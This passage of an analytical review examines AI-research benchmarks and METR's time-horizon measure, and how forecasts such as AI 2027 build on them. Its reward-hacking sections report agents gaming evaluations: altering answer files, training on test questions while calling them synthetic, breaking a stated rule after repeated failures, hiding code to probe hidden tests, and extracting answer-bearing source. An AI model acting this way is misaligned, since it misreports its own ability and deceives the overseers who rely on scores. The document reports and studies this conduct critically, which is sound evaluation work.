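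Most of the gains came from standard techniques, such as adjusting the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model), enlarging the model or swapping one known architecture for another. Agents often started with varied ideas, then found one that worked and spent the remaining hours tuning around it. One agent discovered within the first hour that a particular activation function helped, then mostly varied learning rates and random seeds. GPT-5.4 instead usually wrote one long script in the first hour to run more than a hundred experiments, and waited for it to finish without checking any results before then.

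Agents in PostTrainBench also preferred familiar methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Only Claude agents added reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3% of tasks. The agents mostly adjusted data and settings rather than reconsidering their choice of method.

Sticking to fine-tuning may be sensible under a deadline, and a person with ten hours and one chip might well do the same. Li and colleagues looked directly for new ideas in each model's best of three solutions to each AutoLab task. Of these 252 solutions, 111 stacked several established techniques on a standard approach, and only three contained an idea that clearly went beyond known methods for the task. A human comparison would make this figure more informative, since few engineers invent a method each time they speed up a program. Still, the result shows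 that an agent can earn a high AutoLab score with almost no new ideas. The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 Code and LongCat-2.0, not from Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest average score. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they don't support using the score as a measure of originality.

Zhong and colleagues found that better instructions could change this behaviour. They wrote short guides telling the agent to read widely before starting, prioritise ambitious experiments, and check every hour whether it was merely adjusting settings. Opus's average improvement rose from 10.4% to 20.1%, and GPT-5.4's from 4.4% to 8.1%. On a benchmark about electrical power flow, Opus worked out that the error measure follows from the physical laws of circuits and needs no labelled data. It trained the model directly on that measure, then refined the predictions with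 the circuit equations. This reduced the error by 91%, compared with 64% without the guides.

The agent could evidently reason about physics when prompted, but it was not in the habit of stepping back to reconsider its approach. People supplied that habit after studying its failures, much as research managers do for junior colleagues. The experiment therefore suggests that the models are better at technical research than at managing their own work. Gains on most of the other benchmarks still came from ordinary engineering.

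### Misread results and misleading lessons

Long projects also depend on drawing the right conclusion from each experiment. In AutoLab, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a better solution than the one it submitted, but discarded it after wrongly deciding that it broke the rules. Li and colleagues measured how well agents kept their best results and recovered from changes that made things worse, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.92 or higher for GPU tasks and puzzles but only 0.74 for model development. Agents almost always produced working code in model-development tasks, so implementation wasn't the obstacle. Random variation in training results may explain the lower score, as with autoresearch. These tasks are the closest in the set to AI research, so the low score is more worrying than the overall averages suggest.

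Li and colleagues tested whether agents learn from their own experiments by interrupting runs near the middle. One copy of the agent continued normally, while another received the same program without its history, notes or code comments. The next version was usually better when the agent kept its memory, by 0.04 to 0.15 points for six of the seven models. Kimi K2.7 Code did slightly worse on average with its memory. In some runs, memory also led the agent to keep a premature conclusion or stay near a mediocre solution.

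Lessons from one task were riskier to apply to another. Each model wrote down what it had learned from a successful task, then used those notes on different tasks in the same category. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score rose by 0.093 because its notes stressed checking constraints and undoing bad changes, and none of its runs scored zero any more. Claude Opus 4.7's average hardly changed. In one task it spent six rounds trying to store and reuse earlier results, which had worked before, but the new inputs were mostly different from one another, so there was little to reuse. A good researcher should notice such a difference quickly, but contest problems rarely test this because contestants start each one afresh.

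### Reward hacking

Agents sometimes reward hack, meaning they raise their score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Moukpe and colleagues note that agents on RE-Bench had altered files containing the correct answers or manipulated numerical precision. On PostTrainBench, a later audit of several agents flagged contaminated training data 23 times. Some agents openly trained on the test questions, while others presented copied questions as synthetic examples or built training data around the questions their model had failed. Kimi K2.5 submitted the official version of a model after its own training attempts had failed.

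In one violation, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that the rules prohibited using a paid OpenAI service to generate training data, but did so anyway about four and a half hours later, after repeated failures. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the text the model could see. If so, such memory failures would be more common in longer projects.

Claude Opus 4.6 had both the highest average score and the most cheating flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues infer that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. That may be true, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came second and had no flags, so capability can't be the only cause. Flagged runs receive the base model's score, which lowers the agent's average, so only undetected cheating inflates it.

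The scaffold may also matter. In DeltaML-Bench, 47.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's twelve-hour runs with a simple scaffold were flagged, while no runs with the search scaffold were flagged for either model. Moukpe and colleagues did not test which part of the scaffold made the difference, and the models date from 2025.

Reward hacking damages the proxy because, if undetected, it makes an agent look better at research than it is. It is also a failure of research ability in itself, because a researcher who games the measurement doesn't learn whether an idea works. Li and colleagues found 16 solutions that exploited shortcuts in the evaluation, five times as many as the novel ones. In their experiment with transferred lessons, Gemini 3.1 Pro computed an answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run. Its best score on that task rose by 0.62, although the calculation was no faster.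 If this had been work on a company's training code, the apparent speed-up would have disappeared when the code was used.

### Whether clean tasks leave out the hard parts

The main objection to all these benchmarks is that, like contests, they leave out much of what makes research difficult. Their designers set the goal and supply the scorer, and usually a working starting point, and feedback comes within minutes or hours. An agent could do very well under these conditions and still be little help to a researcher who doesn't yet know what to measure.

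Zhong and colleagues' study supports this objection, because it shows how much work it takes to clean up a task. They first gave an agent 12 tasks with the original research code, and it seriously gamed the evaluation on five of them. The code often lacked clear definitions of the metric, fixed data splits or complete training scripts. For the main study, people reproduced each published result, repaired the data, hid the test set and moved the final scoring out of the agent's reach. They also had to supply a training program for three benchmarks because it was missing from the original release. After this work, auditors flagged none of the runs. The agents' gains therefore depended on a good deal of human labour that the scores don't reflect, including research work such as deciding what a fair measurement would be.

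Less tidy tasks do seem harder, although the available comparisons are rough. DeltaML-Bench uses 48 research repositories largely as their authors left them, and GPT-5 with the simple scaffold improved on the published result in only 9.4% of six-hour runs. Even this set excluded repositories that workers could not get to start training within 15 to 20 minutes. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) used PaperBench, where an agent must rebuild a paper's experiments from scratch. Papers leave out many details, and an error may show up only after hours of computation. GPT-5.5 in Codex, with 24 hours, earned 29.5% of the available marks, while the original PaperBench study reported 41% for machine-learning PhDs with 48 hours. The graders also differed, so the gap between people and current models is uncertain.

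Chen and colleagues' system, which stores plans, results and diagnoses in shared files that later agents can consult, scored 33.7% with the open model GLM-5. Without the shared files, its score fell by 6.4 points. Better record-keeping can evidently make up for part of the difficulty, which suggests that some of the missing research ability cited in the objection is a problem of organisation.

A good reply to the objection is that a lot of work in AI companies already has the form of a clean task. The AutoLab tasks come from problems that engineers had faced. Teams that train models have standard tests, shared code and a previous version to beat. They build the tests and code once and use them for thousands of experiments, so each experiment takes little work to prepare. In this respect, a tidy benchmark may resemble work at a large company more closely than an academic repository does, since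 researchers may have written the repository for one paper and never expected anyone to build on it.

The reply is convincing for work done after a team has set up its measurements. AutoLab and PostTrainBench are better evidence of ability at that work than contests are, because they test skills that companies use directly and make agents run slow experiments with limited computing time. The reply is much less convincing for choosing what to measure and what to try next, where agents had their most serious failures even with a scorer to guide them. Making the tests more like real AI research has improved them mainly as a measure of engineering.

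The fixed scorer also leaves out a difficulty of ordinary post-training. A company releasing a model has to weigh a gain on one test against losses on others, while each PostTrainBench run counts a single test. Scoring every trained model on all seven tests would bring the task closer to the real job, because an agent that raised function calling to 89% but ruined the model's mathematics would lose marks.

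## METR's time horizon

ALE-Bench, PostTrainBench and AutoLab each have their own scale, so a Performance of 1,520 on one can't be compared with 23.2% on another. METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a skilled person would need for the same task. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure, and people who expect AI systems to take over AI research soon often cite it.

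### From task times to a horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The suite combines RE-Bench with a larger collection called HCAST and a set of short tasks, some of which take a person only seconds. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new results, explains the time horizon calculation.

1. METR pays skilled people to do each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the mean is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
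2. It runs the model six times on each task. A program scores the runs, and people review any that look like reward hacking.
3. It fits a logistic curve, which gives the probability of success as a function of the logarithm of the human time.
4. It finds the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × log₂(H/t))),

where t is the human time for a task, H is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

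On the original suite, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so k × log₂(289/27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39. The two horizons are 3.42 doublings apart, so k is about 0.4. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, and the formula gives Opus 4.5 a 43% chance of completing it.

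This slope is shallow. Near the 50% point, doubling the length of a task lowers the predicted success rate by only about ten percentage points, so an error of ten points in the measured success rate can double or halve the horizon. This sensitivity makes most of the difficulties with the measure worse.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. METR advises treating a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because its human testers don't know the project beforehand.

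### The trend and its revisions

Between 2019 and 2025, the longest horizon of any model doubled about every seven months. In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved the tests to different software. The new suite lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for recent ones.

| Model | Horizon on the original suite, minutes | On Time Horizon 1.1, minutes |
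|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Opus 4.5 had about 54 times the horizon of GPT-4 on the original suite and about 91 times on the new one. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The long-run doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, while 89 days means 17-fold growth. METR thinks the added tasks come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. This matters for extending the trend several years ahead, because a modest change in the task list made a large difference to the estimated recent growth rate.

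In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which keeps fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That is much smaller than the uncertainty METR already reported. Even on the larger suite, its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the horizons with this uncertainty included. METR averages only successful human attempts, which makes a task look easier than it is if many people failed. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

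The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. That makes sense, because if every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take a typical expert. Recent models would then have longer horizons than METR reports, and the true trend would be steeper.

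### Why the suite can't resolve values above 16 hours

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a notice that measurements above that length are unreliable. METR needs plenty of tasks on both sides of a 50% point to locate it, but Time Horizon 1.1 has only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of them, and the other 26 have estimated times.

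If a model completes half of those 31 tasks and each task is an independent trial, the standard error of the success rate is about nine percentage points. With the slope from the Opus 4.5 example, nine points correspond to almost a doubling of the horizon. A 95% interval from these tasks alone would extend by a factor of more than three in each direction, so for an estimate of 16 hours it would run from five hours to more than 50. The shorter tasks help determine the slope of the curve, but they can't show where success falls to 50% if the model completes nearly all of them.

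*You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* (2026), an April post, predicted that for this reason METR would be unable to show a significant difference between Mythos and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. METR itself had written in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models. By mid-2026 the suite was close to saturation, just as its results became most relevant to automating research.

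### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibits. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

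METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several long tasks, which were the most informative.

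The way cheating is scored can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose the evidence about long tasks comes from ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and a model solves four, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheated tasks are excluded, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With the earlier slope, the corresponding horizons are about 8, 26 and nearly 70 hours.

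None of the treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can underestimate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. METR could learn more by repeating the affected tasks with the loopholes closed. METR thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so changing it might also reduce cheating.

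METR nevertheless judged that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. The judgement seems reasonable, but it depends less on independent measurement than readers might expect from an outside evaluation. OpenAI also had to approve the published text. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A model could also fall well short of full automation and still speed up research considerably.

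### Why METR links long tasks to AI research

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents at the time often had the knowledge for each step of a task but struggled to carry out a long sequence of steps, which is why METR studies task length. A research project is also a long sequence of steps, so a model's horizon should give some idea of how much of a project it could manage.

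METR excludes tasks that are long only because they combine many separate pieces of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

METR cares about this use of the measure because of the possible consequences. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that, if recent trends continue, agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in less than a decade, and that some economic models predict many years of progress would then happen within months. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts extrapolate coding results, called the time horizon the best available benchmark for predicting very capable AI.

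METR has mostly used horizons to rule danger out. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. This use of the proxy is sound, because a model that usually fails at well-defined software tasks lasting a day is unlikely to run a research programme by itself. Success at such tasks is much weaker evidence that a model could run one, because it could complete them and still choose poor experiments. Once horizons pass 16 hours, METR can no longer use the suite to rule much out and is left with this weaker evidence.

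METR has already broadened its evidence. In its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun and an assessment of conceptual arguments.

### Clean tasks and newcomers' times

RE-Bench contributes only seven tasks to the suite, so the horizon mostly measures ordinary software work. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different horizons, and expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't imply a 12-hour horizon on choosing or interpreting experiments.

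METR's tasks are also cleaner than real work, as are those in AutoLab and PostTrainBench. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

METR's human times also come from newcomers to a codebase, and an engineer who already knows it may need far less time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an estimate of up to ten times less. If a task takes a newcomer ten hours and a team member one, an agent that completes it saves the team only one hour. Naam adds that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research tasks imply far shorter horizons than METR's chart does.

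These objections mostly concern the level of the horizon. If familiarity with the code always makes people ten times faster, a horizon measured against team members would be a tenth as long but would double just as quickly. It would reach any given length about 3.3 doublings later, which is less than ten months at 89 days per doubling. The objection becomes much stronger if agents improve more slowly at messy work than at clean work, because the gap would then keep growing. Testing successive models on messy work would show whether they do.

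### When maintainers review passing code

METR compared automatic scores with human judgement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. An agent receives a description of a problem and changes the code, and the change counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. The Decoder reports that four experienced maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, and would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests.

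Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also had them review human-written code and adjusted the results for how often they rejected it. Even after this adjustment, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was lower than the automatic score, by an average of 24 percentage points according to a summary on daily.dev.

Nobody knows whether the same gap applies to METR's own tasks, but the logistic curve gives an estimate of its effect. With a gap of 24 points, Opus 4.5 would need an automatic success rate of 74% to produce usable work half the time. On its curve, that rate corresponds to tasks of about 48 minutes, compared with 289 minutes for a rate of 50%. The horizon would fall sixfold because the curve's slope is shallow.

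Some of the rejections matter little for AI research. A company may throw away an experiment's code after a week, so the code doesn't need the tidy style that a maintainer wants. But The Decoder also reports that many of the rejected changes had functional errors and failed to fix the underlying problem. In research, such an error can be worse than a crash, because the experiment still produces a number. An agent could thus add to the hidden bugs that OpenAI's research heads described.

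An important limitation, which METR (2026) points out, is that the agents had only one chance, whereas human contributors normally receive comments and revise their code. Some of the rejected changes might have needed only a short correction. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the rejection rate for current models could be quite different. METR found weak evidence that quality as judged by maintainers was improving more slowly than the benchmark score. It would be worth repeating the comparison with newer agents to see whether the gap is growing.

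Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects often check for one particular solution, because a programmer wrote them for a specific change, so they may reject other correct solutions. The true rate of usable work may therefore be higher than the automatic score, although the maintainers' reviews suggest that it was lower for these agents.

### Reliability

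Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of large language models, has objected that a 50% success rate is too low a standard. An employer would not keep an engineer who failed half her assignments. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.5's horizon drops from almost five hours to 27 minutes, and if the same curve held up to 99%, the horizon would be about seven seconds.

The last figure is not a credible estimate. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. It does report that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. Naam gives an 80% horizon of about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the length of tasks that models can do at an 80% success rate has also grown quickly. Marcus's objection is a good reason not to describe a model with a five-hour horizon as able to do five hours of work, but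 it doesn't show that progress has been slow.

Reliability matters less for research when failures are easy to recognise. If a scorer can check the result, a company can run the agent several times and keep the best attempt. This helps less than one would expect from a 50% success rate, because agents tend to fail on the same tasks each time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore raise its success rate from roughly half to about two thirds, but hardly any further.

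Opus 4.5's success rate falls more slowly with task length than it would if long tasks were chains of independent short ones. If a 270-minute project consisted of ten independent 27-minute steps, each with an 80% chance of success, the model would complete all ten only 11% of the time. Its curve gives about 51% for a project of that length. Part of the reason may be that agents notice and repair their mistakes, which Kwa and colleagues considered a main cause of the growth in horizons. It may also be that some long tasks suit a model and others don't. Recovering from errors would help in almost any research project, but an advantage on familiar kinds of software might not carry over.

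### MirrorCode

METR and Epoch AI developed MirrorCode to test much longer programming tasks. The benchmark aims to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. An agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing the original source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output on a set of tests, some of them hidden. The 25 programs include command-line utilities, bioinformatics tools, interpreters and compression software. For the public leaderboard, Epoch AI uses the 15 medium and large programs, each in two programming languages, and runs every task three times.

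Early results came out in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line program, and METR's announcement, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026), called the results evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. That is far longer than the 12-hour horizon METR gave the same model. The figures are compatible because a horizon is an average over varied tasks, and a model may complete much longer tasks when the work suits it.

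Rebuilding a program suits AI agents unusually well. The original program determines the correct output for every input, so it is always clear what the user wants. An agent can work on one feature at a time and compare its output with the original's after each change. The source code of well-known programs may also have been in a model's training data, in which case the agent could partly reproduce it from memory.

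After the full release in June, The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed on the most complex programs. One run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. In July, Clark (2026) also noted in *Import AI 466* that the hardest tasks remained unsolved. Newer models have appeared since, so the top score may be out of date.

MirrorCode is useful for judging the proxy because it separates length from open-endedness. Its tasks can last weeks but have an exact answer, whereas a heuristic contest lasts hours and has no known best answer. The 19-day run shows that an agent can keep working on a single project for that long, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would choose a sensible research question, or notice after two days that the question was a bad one. For AI companies, working on long projects is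 more directly useful in engineering, such as rewriting a large piece of software in a faster language.

### The November 2026 update

In November 2026, METR extended its measurements with more open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the earlier suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report.

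In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs and considered none of them useful. Designing evaluations is part of METR's own research, and it requires judgements that the older tasks left out, such as what to measure and whether the result would mean anything. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and said the models' weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

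This is better evidence about the proxy than most objections to the time horizon, because METR tested coding and judgement in the same study. A probable cause of the gap between the two is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to coding, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. If so, coding horizons could keep doubling while judgement improves much more slowly, and the horizon would become a worse guide to research ability over time.

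The evaluation-design result needs a human comparison, though. METR's staff know their field very well and may reject most proposals from outsiders, including good researchers. METR could ask experienced engineers from other organisations to submit designs under the same conditions, without telling the raters who wrote each one. It could then tell whether the models lack an ability that most researchers have or one that is also rare among people.

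## AI 2027 and later forecasts built on coding scores

If models improve more slowly at research judgement than at coding, forecasts that use coding scores to predict when research will be automated will tend to give dates that are too early. The best-known forecast of this kind accompanied AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at a leading company in early 2027. Research then speeds up so much that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) arrives by the end of that year.

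Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that by publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the "intelligence explosion", the period when AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, had moved to 2028. The group kept the scenario in 2027 because he still thought that was the most likely year.

The AI 2027 scenario is based on its *Timelines Forecast*, which estimates when the leading company will have a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecasters used two methods, and according to *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, every resulting forecast gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder arriving in 2027.

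### Extending the time-horizon trend

One method extends METR's time-horizon trend until it reaches the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. If the horizon is H₀ today, the required horizon is H₁ and the horizon doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂(H₁/H₀) months.

Suppose the required horizon is one working year, or about 2,000 hours, and the current horizon is 16 hours, the minimum METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026. The horizon would have to grow by a factor of 125, which is about seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 28 months, so the trend would reach a working year in September 2028.

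The answer depends heavily on two numbers that nobody knows well. The table gives the wait in months from a 16-hour horizon.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 20 | 28 | 49 |
| Three working years | 25 | 34 | 60 |
| Ten working years | 30 | 41 | 72 |

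These dates, counted from May 2026, range from March 2027 to May 2032. METR's estimates of past growth support doubling times from 89 days to seven months, depending on the period measured. No data support any particular row, because no one has yet seen a superhuman coder whose horizon METR could measure.

The required success rate matters too. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that the forecast uses the 80% success horizon, which is much shorter than the 50% horizon. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours. A working year is nine doublings from there, which lengthens the wait from 28 months to 36.

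The forecasters also thought the trend might be superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. A reasonable argument for this is that someone who can complete a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one-minute tasks to one-hour tasks requires many new skills.

Assuming superexponential growth makes forecasts much shorter. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take 21 months instead of 28. Infinitely many doublings take only 4/0.1 = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. The choice of threshold then matters much less, since moving it from one working year to ten adds about 6 months instead of 13. The starting point also matters less. Much of the forecast therefore depends on the assumed growth pattern rather than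 on current scores.

In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised this part of the model at length, and the forecasters accepted several of the criticisms. They dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth and agreed that a graph they had posted on social media did not closely represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027. A revised version of AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* lengthened one forecaster's timelines moderately and still gave a substantial probability to superhuman coders by 2027. The criticism showed that the early date depended more on the forecasters' judgement than the graph suggested, though it didn't rule out superexponential growth.

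### Adding up the gaps after RE-Bench

The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, then added time for each remaining difference between doing well on those tasks and doing a real engineer's job.

*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* puts saturation of RE-Bench at a score of 1.5, its estimate of the best human level. The forecasters estimated the saturation date by fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores. Such a curve needs a maximum, which is hard to estimate from early scores. When titotal objected that the maximum was a guess, the forecasters agreed but thought a guess was better than not fitting a curve. They also accepted that their saturation dates didn't match their time-horizon forecasts, and that perhaps RE-Bench shouldn't have been in the model.

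FutureSearch, a forecasting company that supplied one of the three sets of estimates, explained in *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* why so much might remain to be done after saturation. A system at that level can write about 500 lines of code for a realistic task that takes a skilled person eight hours, in a controlled environment. A superhuman coder would have to do all the coding in AI research at reasonable cost and 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. It would also have to handle longer projects and larger codebases, and work without feedback from a scorer.

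The median estimates for the gaps add up to between 30 and 75 months, depending on the forecaster, before accounting for AI speeding up its own development. Adding medians probably understates the total, because each gap could be far longer than expected but can't be shorter than zero. But FutureSearch pointed out that every gap also involves longer time horizons, so progress on one may close part of another.

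A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objected that this style of forecasting has a bad record because people are poor at guessing which abilities a job requires, and keep finding new gaps after AI has closed the ones on their list. The reply was that, although people once thought chess required general intelligence, it had generally been clearer that solving earlier benchmarks would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding.

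Later results from METR's evaluation-design task support the critic on one point, because they exposed a weakness in research judgement. The gaps concern engineering, so a list of them was unlikely to include that weakness.

### The automated coder and the 2026 revisions

The group later replaced the superhuman coder with a milestone called the automated coder. An AI system qualifies if the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This standard is easier in one respect, because a system can be worth more than the whole human team without beating the best engineer at everything. But no company is likely to make that choice, so outsiders would have to infer that the milestone had been reached.

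AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. It shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months, and cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one year.

The simple formula gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. An 80% horizon of four hours that doubles every 5.5 months reaches a threshold of three working years in 58 months. Lowering the threshold to one working year removes about 9 months, and shortening the doubling time to 4.25 months removes another 11. The full model has many more parts, but this suggests that nearly half of such a revision can come from a threshold the forecasters chose by judgement.

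By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were calling the method's weaknesses "huge" in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They said it was unclear what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They also said that disagreement about superexponential growth could lead to vastly different predictions. They added two other ways to estimate the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one, their favourite, from coding uplift.

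The uplift method extrapolates uplift minus one, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Suppose, as an invented example, that engineers report working twice as fast with AI, an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 9, and uplift minus one doubles every six months. It then has to grow from 1 to 8, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. If the engineers overestimate the help they get and the true uplift is 1.25, it has to grow from 0.25 to 8, which takes five doublings, or 30 months. The forecast is therefore sensitive to errors in self-reported uplift.

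Uplift is still a better starting point than a benchmark score because it measures an effect on real work, so forecasters don't have to guess how a score on clean tasks translates into usefulness. A forecast that starts from uplift still depends on a guess about what happens after coding is automated.

Changing the model can also change the forecast date by years. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR built a simpler version with eight parameters, and it predicted 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

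### How the 2025 predictions fared

AI 2027 made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace and that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted rate. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July after more data came in, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put overall progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted rate.

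A slower pace delays the events in the AI 2027 scenario but keeps them in the same order. The scenario's takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, starts about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after it. At 65% of the predicted pace, these figures become 32 and 51 months, which puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it runs from about August 2027 to the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo gave the late 2027 to mid-2029 range, but expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay the takeoff further unless AI compensated for it.

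The 65% average mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level, by the forecasters' own estimate. Revenue was at 80% of the prediction, and a reply noted that it had since passed the forecast.

The uplift figure matters more than the average for judging the proxy. Benchmark scores came much closer to the predictions than did the speed-up they were supposed to indicate. Someone who had known the 2025 scores in advance would still have greatly overestimated how much AI was helping researchers then. A lag could explain this, since companies need time to reorganise their work around new tools. In that case, a good score would still predict later uplift.

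### From faster coding to faster research

In the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), automated coding is only the first stage. In the second, AI acquires research taste, and in the third, its improvements lead to further improvements.

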